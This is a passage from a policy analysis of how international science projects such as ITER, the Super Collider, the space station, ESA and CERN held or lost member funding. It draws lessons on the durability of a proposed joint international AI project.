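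The arrears are hard to quantify. The payment schedule in the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request* lists a total American cash contribution to construction of $1.313 billion, with about $610 million through 2025, nothing in 2026, and the remaining $703 million after 2026. The schedule has no line for overdue payments, so skipping a year adds to future costs without showing a debt. The other members, who have to pay salaries and contractors in the meantime, may still consider the skipped payments overdue.

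### What the cuts cost

The 2008 cut did little damage to the reactor. Ikeda expected only a minimal delay. ITER's spokesman, Neil Calder, told Agence France-Presse that the cut would delay equipment but had not deprived the project of cash, according to World Nuclear News' *US suspends financial participation in Iter*. Orbach's letter shows that the United States was holding back cash too, but ITER had barely started and did not need much that year. A 2007 review had also found that ITER's design needed extensive changes, so for many parts the Americans did not yet know exactly what to build.

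The later cuts probably did not cause much of ITER's delay either. The members originally planned to finish construction in 2016. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delays to difficult engineering, the division of the work among so many partners, poor management, rising costs and the pandemic, and does not list American funding as a cause. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* reports that Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's current head, told The Economist that the project could replace any member's contribution, although finding a substitute might take time.

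The United States did more obvious harm to its own budget. In 2011 its ITER office estimated that meeting the schedule would require annual funding to rise quickly from $80 million to $350 million, according to Fusion Power Associates' *US ITER Cost Estimates Revealed* (2014). The government later planned on a steady $225 million a year instead, which stretched the work over more years, during which the department had to keep paying staff while prices rose. GAO found that delays had added $544 million to the estimated American cost between 2008 and 2013. It attributed the delays partly to limited American funding and partly to ITER's own late schedule, without separating the two.

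The damage to the country's reputation is harder to measure. After the 2008 cut, 21 American fusion researchers wrote to Congress and the administration that the cut would mark the United States as an unreliable partner. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, warned that other countries might hesitate to work with the United States on future projects. Robert Aymar, Ikeda's predecessor at ITER, thought the country might lose its chance to host the International Linear Collider, a proposed particle accelerator, because of the missed payment. Barry Barish, who led the research for the collider, thought the ITER cut had hurt that chance more than the same bill's large cut to the collider's own budget.

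These people knew the field well, but most of them had an interest in getting the money back. No country has built the collider, so Aymar's prediction was never tested. None of the other members left ITER.

ITER's experience suggests that a joint AI project could survive a small member missing a year of payments, but it is much less reassuring about the largest member. The United States was paying about 9% of ITER's construction cost, and the other members could work around a missed year of US funding. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would supply 52% of the capital, and the other members could hardly work around losing that.

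### Is the United States an unusually bad partner?

Aymar argued that the United States had special difficulty keeping its promises, partly because it was the only ITER party that had not ratified the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under the convention, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

He was wrong about this. India, the European Union and France, where the reactor stands, had not joined the convention either. The EU cannot join, because only states may. In any case, the State Department has long accepted that much of the convention reflects customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have ratified the convention.

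According to the Department of Energy, the United States joined ITER through a congressional-executive agreement, while the other six members joined by treaty. This legal difference does not explain the cut any better, because a Senate vote for a treaty in 2006 would not have put any money in the 2008 budget.

Aymar made a stronger point when he said that one Congress cannot make the next one pay. Albrecht Wagner, who directed the German particle physics laboratory DESY, agreed that the United States was unreliable but did not think yearly budgets were a good excuse. Germany and other countries also budget for one or two years at a time, he told Physics Today, but German lawmakers consult the affected agencies before they make cuts. If he was right, a rule requiring Congress to hear from the project before cutting its money might help even without multiyear funding. Such a rule would have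 been useful in December 2007, when congressional leaders rewrote the budget in a hurry, though they could have waived it.

Other countries have let their partners down too. Britain pulled out of the research for the linear collider and nearly left the Gemini telescopes, which it shared with six other countries. Kenneth Pounds, a former head of the British agency that funded this kind of research, still rated the United States nine out of ten as a partner over more than 40 years.

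### Why the United States stayed

One reason to stay was that ITER remained a good deal even at the higher price. The United States pays for a small part of the construction and gets access to all the research. In 2024 a panel of the department's fusion advisers rated ITER "absolutely central" to their field. Much of the American money also goes to American companies and laboratories.

Leaving would also have saved less money than it seemed to, because under the agreement a member that withdraws still owes its full share of the construction cost. By 2026 the United States had completed more than 54% of its share of the work and delivered all the parts of the magnet at the reactor's centre, according to US ITER's *Project Update* (2026).

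Congress also had little need to take the United States out of ITER, because it could cut the payments without giving up membership. In his letter, Orbach told ITER that the United States would not pay its 2008 cash contribution but would keep taking part in the council's business.

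## Why did Congress cancel the Super Collider and keep the space station in 1993?

Congress often underfunded ITER but never withdrew from it after construction began. In October 1993, however, it had cancelled an earlier physics project, the Superconducting Super Collider, after the project had spent about $2 billion and dug nearly 15 miles of tunnel in Texas. Four months before that, the same House had saved the American-led space station by a single vote.

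Both projects were badly over budget and faced a Congress desperate to cut the deficit. Two cases are too few to prove why big projects survive, but they can rule out some popular explanations.

### Two projects in trouble

The collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile ring of superconducting magnets and smashed them together at almost the speed of light. Physicists would have searched the debris for new particles, above all the Higgs boson, which helps explain why other particles have mass. *Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, puts the planned collision energy at nearly three times that of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, where physicists eventually found the Higgs.

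The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995, gives the first cost estimate as about $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars. That estimate included no allowance for unexpected costs, so some of the later increase came from inflation and from items that planners had left out. In 1989, four years before Congress cancelled the collider, a senior official at the energy department said the government would build it for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to FYI's *Looking Back* (1993), an article in the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter.

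By 1991 the collider's estimated cost was $8.25 billion. In June 1993 GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put it above $11 billion. Congress was complaining about the expense, but its yearly limits on funding were increasing it. The report warned that these limits would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion by stretching out the work.

The space station was older than the Super Collider and in some ways in worse shape. Ronald Reagan announced it in January 1984 and invited other countries to join. Europe, Japan and Canada signed agreements in 1988, but NASA kept redesigning the station and by 1993 had put none of it in orbit. A chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report, *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration*, gives an original cost of $8 billion and a later projection of $38 billion, which includes launches and about $10 billion already spent on earlier versions.

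### One vote on Wednesday, 130 on Thursday

The collider was once popular in Congress. Only 93 House members voted to cut its funding in 1989, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108*, and an attempt to cancel it in 1991 also failed, according to APS's *October 1993*. The House first voted to end the project in 1992, but the Senate saved it.

The station's supporters went into 1993 more confident. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, expected to win by about 20 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). On Wednesday 23 June, he won by one. Congressional aides told the newspaper that the narrow result made the House much more likely to kill the collider the next day. The House then voted to kill it by a margin of 130 votes.

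The one-vote win was only on the station's authorization. Five days later, the House approved its funding by 24 votes. FYI's *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993) mentions two possible reasons for the wider margin. NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, had spent eight hours telephoning members, and some members were missing from an unusual Monday session.

| House vote | Collider (keep–cut or cancel) | Station (keep–cancel) |
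|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 330–93 | |
| 1991 | 251–165 | |
| 1992 | 181–232 | 237–181 |
| June 1993 | 150–280 | 216–215, then 220–196 |
| October 1993 | 143–282 | |
| June 1994 | | 278–152 |

The collider still had supporters on the committees that controlled spending. They kept its critics out of most of the negotiations between the two houses and restored its funding in full, which annoyed other members. On 19 October the House voted to send its negotiators back with instructions to end the project (FYI, *House Vote on Termination of the SSC*, 1993). According to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*, the collider's supporters in the Senate knew by then that they couldn't save it again.

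The station survived by one vote on 23 June, so anything that changed a single member's mind was decisive. The gap in support between the two projects is more informative than the station's narrow win. At least 66 members who voted for the station did not vote for the collider the next day.

The collider would have lost the key House vote in 1993 even without the new members, by roughly 200 votes to 115. FYI reports that 81 of the 113 newcomers who voted opposed it, many of them having promised voters to cut spending. But the House had already turned against the collider before the 1992 election, so its defeat was only partly a political reversal. Many members had changed their minds as the cost grew.

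### Everyone was waiting for Japan

The collider's critics kept pointing out that other countries weren't paying for it. In January 1991 the energy department planned to raise $1.7 billion abroad. By the end of September 1992 it had about $15 million, less than 1% of the target, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992).

Even that was mostly a discount, because Chinese and Russian laboratories agreed to make parts for up to half of what the department thought the work was worth, and the department counted the difference as a foreign contribution. India had promised $50 million in equipment, but only about $1 million of it was under contract. Talks with South Korea stalled because the department would not guarantee the Koreans a chance to bid for magnet contracts. Western European governments had already committed most of their physics money to CERN.

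That left Japan, from which the department was hoping for $1.355 billion, according to AIP. Japanese officials told GAO's investigators that they needed to see strong support from both the White House and Congress before contributing anything. Meanwhile, members of Congress were citing the missing foreign money as a reason to withdraw their support. By 1993 the department expected only about $400 million from abroad.

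The Office of Technology Assessment blames the poor response partly on timing. The United States sought partners after it had already made the main engineering decisions and chosen a site near Dallas, so Japan would have been paying for an American machine. Riordan and colleagues add that American physicists had moved towards a national project because they feared losing the lead to Europe, while others wanted a world laboratory.

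Japan might have broken the deadlock by pledging money that fell due only once Congress had appropriated its own share for the year. Congress could then have counted on that money. CERN did something similar for the LHC, obtaining commitments from non-member countries before going ahead with the full-energy design. The founders of a joint AI project could face the same problem, since nobody will want to buy chips until the United States has paid, and Congress will want to know who else is paying.

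### Did foreign partners save the station?

The station had substantial foreign backing, which the collider lacked. Japan expected to spend $3 billion on its laboratory module, Europe was considering a programme of similar size, and Canada was spending about $1 billion on robotics. Japanese officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that cancellation could have "catastrophic" consequences for their space programme. Yet 215 members of the House voted to cancel the station.

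One reason may be that the United States didn't need most of what Europe, Japan and Canada were building for the station. NASA had insisted from the start that it would build the station with or without them, and it treated the European and Japanese modules as useful extras. Canada's robotics were essential, but Canada had agreed to hand over all its hardware and plans if it left the project. A member of Congress could therefore see the partners' losses as mainly the partners' problem.

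The foreign agreements may still have changed a vote or two in June 1993, when the station had none to spare, but they clearly did not make it safe. Foreign money might have helped the collider too, but it would have had to change about 65 votes.

### Cost, scandal and jobs

Cost growth alone can't explain why Congress cancelled the Super Collider, because the station's estimate had grown faster. The LHC's cost also rose, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs to more than 4.3 billion, and CERN finished it anyway. Riordan and colleagues credit CERN's governing council, where science ministries dealt with overruns among themselves. No parliamentary committee could summon the project's manager to explain the overruns, and the project didn't face an annual vote on whether to continue.

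It may have mattered more that NASA could shrink the station. The 1993 redesign let members vote for a cheaper version and tell their voters they had saved money. Brown told the House that NASA had taken $700 million less than the president requested, and that the spending committee had used the difference for housing, veterans and other programmes. The collider was harder to trim because it needed a complete ring to work. Riordan and colleagues think a smaller machine at an existing laboratory would have survived and found the Higgs much earlier. That sounds plausible, but nobody can test it, and by 1993 it was too late to switch to a smaller machine.

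The collider also had the more embarrassing scandals. According to Time, investigators found that its staff had spent public money on parties, liquor and $56,000 worth of potted plants. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary dismissed the consortium of universities that ran the project. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who supported the collider, thought small scandals were about the only part of it his colleagues could understand.

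NASA also had management problems, but it promised to fix them before the vote on its funding. Louis Stokes, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, supported the station on condition that NASA adopt an outside panel's reforms immediately, according to FYI's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993). It's hard to say how much this helped, because O'Leary was promising reform for the Super Collider too.

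Jobs better explain the gap. The energy department received 43 bids for the collider site, according to Physics Today's *Tunnel Visions*, and once it had chosen one, every losing bidder had less reason to care about the project. The station supported more jobs in more places. A spokesman for the collider laboratory said his project was big enough to be a target but didn't employ enough people across the country to protect it. In the station debate, Dana Rohrabacher of California argued that the station would employ engineers who had lost defence work at the end of the Cold War.

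The jobs argument didn't persuade everyone. NASA told Charles Schumer, then a New York congressman, that the station brought his state 153 jobs. Schumer calculated that each one cost taxpayers more than $126,000 and called the station a boondoggle.

Presidential effort is harder to judge. FYI cites accounts that describe Bill Clinton's support for the collider as anything from a "medium" effort to none worth mentioning. The second view came from Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Republican senator from Texas who was fighting his economic plan and had a motive to blame him. Clinton had little political stake in the collider, since George H. W. Bush had championed it and both Texas senators were Republicans. The station had also started under a Republican, but Clinton's administration had just redesigned it, so cancelling it would have looked more like his own failure.

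### How Russia changed the argument

The collider had lost its geopolitical purpose. During the Cold War, leading the world in physics had seemed good for national security, but GAO testified in May 1993 that the collider would produce no direct national security benefits. The station gained a new purpose that autumn.

In September 1993 Vice President Al Gore and Viktor Chernomyrdin, Russia's prime minister, agreed to merge their countries' station plans. The deal would save NASA money and give the administration something to offer Moscow. The invitation depended partly on Russia following the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement to restrict exports of missile technology. The United States also planned to pay Russia nearly $650 million for equipment.

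Supporters argued that this would keep Russian rocket engineers busy at home, so they wouldn't sell their skills to governments that wanted missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment said only that scientific agreements might help prevent such expertise from spreading. The supporters' argument makes sense, but nobody can know how many engineers would otherwise have left.

The Russian deal can't explain the station's survival in June 1993, because it came later, although talks were already under way. It may well explain the result on 29 June 1994, when the House rejected another amendment by Tim Roemer, the station's most persistent opponent, by 278 votes to 152, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 103rd Congress > House > Vote 902*. This was the same Congress, so dozens of members had changed their position or turned up when they hadn't before.

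Russia's involvement was probably not the only reason the station survived. Its design had stabilized by then, NASA had changed how it managed the project, and members who wanted to prove they could cut spending had already canceled the collider. But a foreign-policy purpose gave members a reason to support the station even if they cared little about the science.

Russia also became a partner the station could not work without, because it would supply guidance, fuel, early living quarters and the crew's lifeboats. Some members of Congress disliked depending on a country whose politics were so unstable. Europe, Japan and Canada resented not being consulted.

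An essential partner is harder to ignore, but it can also use its position to bargain. In early 1994 Canada decided to stop building its robotics for the station. Clinton persuaded it to continue, and the United States took over part of the cost. In Forethought's plan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be similarly essential because they help make chips. A US government would find it awkward to abandon them, but any one of them could threaten to leave and ask for better terms.

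### Did the cancellation damage American credibility?

Few foreign governments lost much on the collider, because few had paid anything. By September 1992 foreign laboratories had completed only about $3.6 million of the contributed work. Texas lost far more and demanded a $539 million refund, on top of shutdown costs that the energy department put at $568 million, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994).

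The best evidence about trust comes from interviews that the Office of Technology Assessment held with foreign officials and scientists within two years of the cancellation. Many of them questioned whether the United States could keep funding a long project, partly because of the collider's sudden end. But they complained at least as much about older cases.

European space officials usually brought up a mission to study the poles of the Sun. NASA and the European Space Agency agreed in 1979 to send one spacecraft each. In 1981, to close a budget gap, NASA cancelled its own without warning. European scientists had spent $15 million on instruments for it. NASA pointed to a clause that let either side withdraw if it ran short of money, but the Europeans said they had expected NASA to use the clause only in an extreme case. They eventually flew their spacecraft without a NASA counterpart, with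 over $500 million worth of American help that included a launch and a power source.

Japan had its own grievance, over a planned American plant that would turn coal into liquid fuel. In 1980 Japan and West Germany each agreed to pay about a quarter of the plant's cost. Oil prices then fell, Ronald Reagan's new administration wanted to stop paying, and the three governments ended the project in June 1981. Interviewees told the Office of Technology Assessment that the cancellation had hurt the careers of the Japanese officials who had arranged Japan's part.

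This history helps explain why Japan wanted proof of American support before it paid for the collider. Japan already doubted that support, and the cancellation confirmed its doubts.

These complaints were also useful in negotiations. One American analyst cited by the office thought the Europeans had become skilled at using American guilt over the solar mission as a bargaining chip. Governments' later actions are better evidence than their complaints, and the office found no shortage of countries that wanted the United States as a partner. Japan stayed in the space station project, and Japan, Russia and the European Union kept designing ITER with the Americans.

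CERN also asked the United States for about $400 million towards the LHC. In 1994 an advisory panel told the energy department to join, partly because this would strengthen the country's credibility as a future host. The department was expected to recommend about $40 million a year for a decade. The United States did contribute, but to a European machine that it didn't control. The clearest lasting effect of the cancellation is that the most powerful collider in the world is near Geneva, and American physicists have to go there to use it.

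The United States went on to build most of the space station, so some of the larger claims made about the Super Collider's cancellation have proved less accurate. In October 1993 scientists and policy experts told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that the cancellation might be a turning point for big science in the United States, and Time asked whether the country would ever attempt anything so large again.

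Partners did start asking for more protection. After the solar mission, European negotiators wanted deeper consultation, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the partners had decided, because of the station, never to accept such a lopsided arrangement again. In 1995 members of the House introduced a bill to authorize $13.1 billion for the station through 2001, mainly to reassure the other countries.

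### What the 1998 agreement settled

When Russia joined, the partners had to replace their 1988 agreement. Fifteen governments signed a new one in Washington on 29 January 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries. It is binding under international law, but Clinton treated it as an executive agreement and did not ask the Senate for a treaty vote. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment had advised against using treaties for science projects, because they are slow to change and had not stopped Congress from withholding money. It noted that no American science project had gone through treaty ratification.

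The 1998 agreement gives NASA the lead in managing the station, and separate agreements between NASA and the other space agencies set out the details. Each partner owns the parts it supplies and keeps legal control over them. If Canada leaves, it must make sure the United States can keep using the Canadian robotics.

The agreement is much weaker on money. Each partner's financial obligations depend on its own budget procedures and on whether its legislature provides the funds. Each government promises only to do its best to obtain them and to warn the others if it can't. It may also leave with a year's notice, during which the partners are supposed to negotiate the terms of its exit. Congress could therefore have ended funding for the station, as it did for the collider, without breaking the agreement.

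The partners have probably stayed together more because of the hardware than because of these clauses. The Russian segment provides propulsion and the American segment generates most of the electricity, so neither country could easily run the station alone, and the governments have extended its life several times. Software is less likely to create this kind of dependence, because a member can copy a model and leave. Forethought's proposal to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would help, but only until somebody trained a better model.

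## Do contracts and jobs at home protect a project?

The space station employed people in many more places than the Super Collider did, which probably won it votes in 1993. Governments can plan for this kind of support by making sure a project spends each member's money at home.

The idea that contracts and jobs at home protect a project assumes that the people who benefit from its funding care about it more than taxpayers do. American funding for ITER in 2025 came to $200 million, or about 60 cents for each person in the country, and hardly anyone would write to Congress to save that amount. But a company that makes parts for the reactor might have to lay off staff if the money stopped, so its owners, workers and mayor have a good reason to complain. They will still be there after an election and can make the same case to the next government.

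It's hard to measure how many votes local contracts and jobs win. Simply comparing legislators' votes with spending in their districts would mislead, because agencies and contractors often place work where they already have powerful supporters. The station and the collider offer a better comparison, but they differed in much more than jobs.

### How ITER spends its members' money at home

ITER's members contribute mostly in kind. The founding agreement divides the reactor into packages of components and assigns each package to one or more members. Each member's domestic agency agrees the specifications with the ITER Organization and then orders the parts, mostly from the member's own industry. When the parts arrive, ITER credits the member with a value the members fixed in advance, whatever the parts cost to make. If American manufacturers charge twice as much as expected, the United States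 pays the difference. This is one reason the estimated American cost could grow several times over while the American share stayed at one eleventh.

Most of the American money therefore stays in the United States. The energy department estimated the American share at $4 billion to $6.5 billion, and only about $1.3 billion of that is cash for ITER. The other 67% to 80% pays for American equipment and the office that manages it.

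Domestic contracts may have protected ITER's funding, but mainly the part that American firms receive. The Trump administration's recent budget requests suggest that this part is safer than the rest, since they include money for equipment but no cash for the ITER Organization, which needs cash to pay its staff in France.

### How the European Space Agency guarantees contracts

The European Space Agency (ESA), which has 23 member states, collects money from governments and spends it in the countries that paid, a rule it calls geographical return. A country's return coefficient is its share of the value of all contracts divided by its share of all contributions, and the ideal is 1. If a country pays 10% of contributions and its firms win 7% of contracts by value, its coefficient is 0.7. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so advanced work can count for more than routine work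 at the same price.

JAXA's *Annex V*, the Japanese space agency's online copy of the relevant part of ESA's founding convention, explains what happens when a country's coefficient is below the minimum. ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter, and its council formally reviews them every three years. The council may never set the minimum lower than 0.8. If a country is below the minimum, ESA's director general must propose a way to correct this within a year under the normal contract rules. If the country is still below it after that year, the director general must propose a remedy that overrides those rules, so a firm's nationality could then matter more than the quality of its bid.

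ESA also sets minimums for each category of programme, so extra work on rockets can't make up for missing work on satellites. It audits companies to check that the work takes place in the country that gets the credit.

European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts the actual ratio at between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. Under the convention's formula, the ratio can't be below 1 for every member, because if some countries get less than their share of the contracts, others must get more. The figures may be the minimum that any member can expect.

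Governments value the guarantee. SpaceNews notes that they might hesitate to pay without it, and in November 2025 they pledged a record €22.1 billion for the next three years. Guaranteed contracts also gave British firms a reason to defend the budget, and the UK Space Agency's *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report* describes a successful effort to win those firms more ESA contracts. But the British government's contribution was still among the most sharply reduced, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25*.

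ESA has been trying to loosen the rule. In December 2024 a group of officials and industry representatives recommended fewer separate targets and more flexible programmes. De Selding reported in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that from 2026 ESA would let lead contractors choose the best team regardless of nationality, though it might ask them to change subcontractors later. ESA planned to try this first in a competition for new rockets, where governments would adjust their contributions to match what their firms had won. In December 2025 the agency's director general still described the wider reform as something ESA would do in the future (Aschbacher, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*, 2025).

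### Who kept Austria in CERN?

On 7 May 2009 Johannes Hahn, Austria's science minister, proposed leaving CERN. Membership cost €16 million a year, about 2% of CERN's budget. It took up 70% of what his ministry spent on international cooperation in the natural sciences, and he wanted to use the money for research grants and five smaller international projects, according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009). Eleven days later the chancellor, Werner Faymann, overruled him.

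Scientists led the protest. Prominent physicists wrote letters, and an online petition collected 32,461 signatures in two weeks (Spiegel and Ellmeier 2009, *Hahn’s False Move*). When the petition had reached 20,000, the physicist Walter Kutschera pointed out that this was already about a hundred times the number of particle physicists in Austria. CERN mattered so much to them because they had nowhere comparable to go. Christian Fabjan, who directed Austria's Institute of High Energy Physics, expected particle physics in Austria to fade away within five to ten years without CERN.

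Austrian companies had something to lose too. They were running more than 30 projects for CERN, and the insurer Uniqa provided health insurance for CERN's staff. Anton Rebhan, a physicist in Vienna, claimed that Uniqa's contract brought in 2.5 times Austria's annual contribution, or about €40 million. An insurer has to spend much of its revenue on medical bills, so Austria gained much less. The contract was still worth defending, but neither Physics Today nor Spiegel and Ellmeier mention any campaign by Uniqa or the other suppliers. In the debate, the contracts came up mainly when other people cited them. Die Presse's *Was spricht für und was gegen die Mitgliedschaft?* (2009), for example, listed them among the reasons to stay.

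Erwin Pröll, the governor of Lower Austria, may have mattered more than the companies. In 2007 he signed a contract with CERN for help with MedAustron, a cancer treatment centre he wanted to build in Wiener Neustadt (Land Niederösterreich's *Vertragsunterzeichnung* (2007)). He opposed leaving CERN because it would threaten the centre, according to US Embassy Vienna's *Austrian Government Scraps Plan to Leave CERN* (2009). Pröll belonged to the same party as Hahn, so the minister faced opposition from his own side as well as from the chancellor's Social Democrats.

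The voting rules also helped the protesters, because leaving required a unanimous vote of the ministers. Faymann announced that ministers from his party would not vote to leave, citing Austria's international reputation. Spiegel and Ellmeier suspect that Hahn's proposal was partly a move in a wider quarrel between the coalition parties.

Austria's U-turn on leaving CERN is encouraging but weak evidence that a project can survive an election. One minister had acted without consulting his partners, and the sum was only about 0.5% of the science budget (Banks 2009, *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out*). A newly elected government that had agreed in advance to leave would have been much harder to stop.

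### Congress funded the Lunar Gateway, but NASA stopped it

The Lunar Gateway was to be a small space station orbiting the Moon, where astronauts would stop on their way to the surface. Two American companies, Northrop Grumman and Lanteris, held NASA's contracts for the first modules. Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were supplying other parts.

In May 2025 the White House proposed cancelling Gateway, but in July Congress gave it $2.6 billion in a tax and spending law. This roughly fits the idea that contracts give a project political defenders, although Gateway's supporters also wanted to stay ahead of China.

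In March 2026, NASA suspended Gateway to focus on a base on the Moon's surface. *NASA Convening Artemis International Partners Next Week* (2026) reports that days earlier, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, had said he did not yet know what NASA would propose. Next Wave Wire's *NASA's Shift on Moon Base Timeline Adds Pressure for Europe's Space Plans* (2026) reports that NASA requested no new discretionary money for Gateway for fiscal 2027 and assigned the programme to work on the base.

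American aerospace firms had less reason to fight this than a plain cancellation, because a Moon base also needs habitats, power and vehicles. By May, NASA had chosen Blue Origin, Astrolab and Lunar Outpost for early work on the base. Companies want contracts and don't much mind whether they come from a project with foreign partners.

The partners were in a worse position. Europe had committed €787.5 million to its Gateway modules, which Thales Alenia Space was building, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de la station lunaire Gateway est un désastre stratégique*. In return, NASA had promised seats for European astronauts. Aschbacher now had to ask whether Europe could use those seats for trips to the lunar surface, and what more it would have to contribute (Space War's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*). Some of the European hardware already existed. In June, ESA decided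 to keep building the rest, according to Lenta.ru's *Европа продолжит создание отменной США окололунной станции Gateway* (2026).

Aschbacher responded by calling for Europe to depend less on American decisions (Jones, 2026, *ESA chief calls for greater European space autonomy*). But in September NASA announced that Italy, whose companies had a leading role in Gateway, would spend $5 billion on a habitat for the new base. *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts* (Parsonson, 2026) describes the money as the price of sending two Italians to the Moon.

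Gateway shows that contracts influence only the government of the country where the work takes place. Jobs in Turin gave Italy a reason to stay with NASA but did not give the US government a reason to stay with Gateway. A member of a joint AI project that fears the United States will leave should therefore care more about what the project buys there than about the contracts its own firms receive.

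### What it costs to spread the work

Dividing the work among members makes a project slower and more expensive. Six of ITER's members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, partly because each wanted to learn how to make it. Europe and South Korea built different sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and in 2022 ITER disclosed that the edges of some sections were too far from their planned shape to weld without repairs. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistake, but each additional manufacturer adds a join where parts may not fit.

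Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made a similar complaint about ESA in a report for the European Union, arguing that geographical return had made Europe's rocket industry inefficient and slow to adapt. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, a position paper from the space industry's trade association, accepts the case for faster procurement but calls for protecting newer members' opportunities.

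Spreading the work may still be worth the extra cost if it makes partners more reliable. In the earlier example, a country pays 10 for a share worth 15 if the project succeeds and 3 if it fails, and it relies on two partners who are each 80% likely to stay. Its average gain is 0.68. If spreading the work raises the price to 11, each partner must become about 85% likely to stay to keep that gain the same. That sounds achievable for a 10% increase in cost. But if the price rose to 13, each partner would need to be about 94% likely to stay, which seems hard to achieve with a few contracts.

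Firms may also defend a project that is no longer worth continuing. The companies building Europe's Gateway modules get paid whether or not the station ever flies. The modules may still be useful elsewhere, but the companies would want to finish them either way. An AI project could fall behind private developers within a year or two, and its contractors might keep governments paying for a model that nobody wanted to use.

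### Who would defend a joint AI project?

CERN's fiercest defenders in Austria were people who couldn't replace it, while Gateway's American contractors could hope for other work. Many of the companies that would supply an AI project look unlikely to defend it strongly, because they too could find other business. Chipmakers have plenty of other customers and could resell a cancelled order quickly as long as chips are scarce. A power company would care more if it had built a plant for the project, but it might be able to sell the electricity to another data centre.

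Local support for data centres would be mixed. Construction employs many people for a few years, but a finished data centre needs few staff for its size, and neighbours may worry about their electricity bills. A local politician might fight to keep the building open, but if a private company offered to take over the lease, most of the jobs and tax revenue would remain even if the project ended.

University researchers are the group most like Austria's physicists, because few of them can afford to experiment on the largest models. The European AI laboratory, EFAI, could win their loyalty by giving them much of the computing time its members may supply. Researchers are a small group of voters, as Austria's particle physicists were, but those physicists got tens of thousands of people to sign a petition with them. An AI project kept under military security would have more trouble winning such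 support, because few outsiders would use it.

Giving every member's firms a proportional share of the work, as ESA does, would also be difficult. Training a frontier model works best when the chips are close together, and only a few companies can make those chips. Members could more easily share out the data centres that run the finished model, the power supply and the safety testing. They could also let firms compete first and then ask governments to pay in proportion to what their firms had won, as ESA planned for its new rockets. That would be quicker, but it would not firmly commit governments to funding the project, because those whose firms lost could pay less.

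AI companies would probably split according to who got the work. The companies that built Forethought's project under contract would have billions of dollars at stake in its survival. The companies left out would face a government-funded competitor, and they could tell a new government that they could build the same thing at no cost to taxpayers. Letting them buy equity, as Forethought proposes, would give them something to lose if the project ended. But a company with a small stake in the project and a large business of its own might still earn more if the project failed than if it succeeded.

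Smaller firms have less of a conflict. AMD, which has pledged support for EFAI, sells far fewer AI chips than its rival Nvidia and would benefit from a laboratory whose researchers know how to use its products. The leading developers are harder to win over. A project that hired one of them as its main builder would gain a powerful defender, but that company could also learn from the work and then lobby to take it private.

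## Does agreement with the opposition beforehand make a commitment last?

Contractors and scientists can defend a project after an election, but the new government decides whether to leave. Its ministers were usually in opposition when their predecessors signed. If they supported the project then, the other members have some idea of what they will do in office, and ministers who wanted to leave would have to explain why they had changed their minds.

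Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning every election. The party that founded the project always keeps the country in. When the other party wins, it has a 40% chance of withdrawing if nobody consulted it and a 10% chance if it agreed to the project in advance. A country that leaves never returns. After three elections, the chance that the country is still a member is 51% without the agreement and 86% with it. If the project benefits only countries that stay through all three elections, its founders could give up as much as 40% of its value to secure the other party's agreement and be no worse off.

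These numbers are invented, and no one can estimate real ones from history. Most of the best-known cases are American, because a president who wants a treaty nearly always needs votes from the other party.

### Wilson left the senators at home

Republicans won control of the Senate in November 1918. A month later Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, sailed to the Paris peace conference to negotiate the League of Nations. He took no senators, and the only Republican among his fellow negotiators was a retired diplomat. In March 1919 Henry Cabot Lodge, the leading Republican on foreign policy, announced that 37 Republican senators and senators-elect, enough to block a treaty, could not accept the League's draft covenant.

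The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919. In March 1920 it voted 49–35 in favour, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed, and the United States never joined the League of Nations.

Excluding the Republicans was a mistake, but it did not make defeat inevitable. The version of the treaty that nearly passed included Lodge's reservations, chiefly that the United States would have no duty to defend other League members unless Congress agreed in each case. Wilson told Democrats to vote against it, and 23 did. If seven of them had voted for it instead, the treaty would have passed, although Wilson might still have refused to ratify it.

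Franklin Roosevelt's administration was determined not to repeat this with the United Nations. In 1944 Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, showed draft plans to eight senators from both parties. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator and former isolationist, was part of the American delegation that helped write the UN Charter in San Francisco the next year. He pressed for a clause, which became part of Article 51, that let countries defend one another without waiting for the Security Council. The Senate approved the Charter 89–2 in July 1945, and the Republicans kept the United States in the UN when they won the presidency in 1952.

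Joint drafting gave Vandenberg a text he could defend as partly his own. But the Second World War had also discredited isolationism. The United States would also have a veto in the Security Council, so the UN could not order it to fight. Wilson's opponents had feared the League could do that. Roosevelt had wanted the veto too, so one of the best answers to Republican objections was in the plan before Vandenberg reached San Francisco.

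### Kyoto and New START

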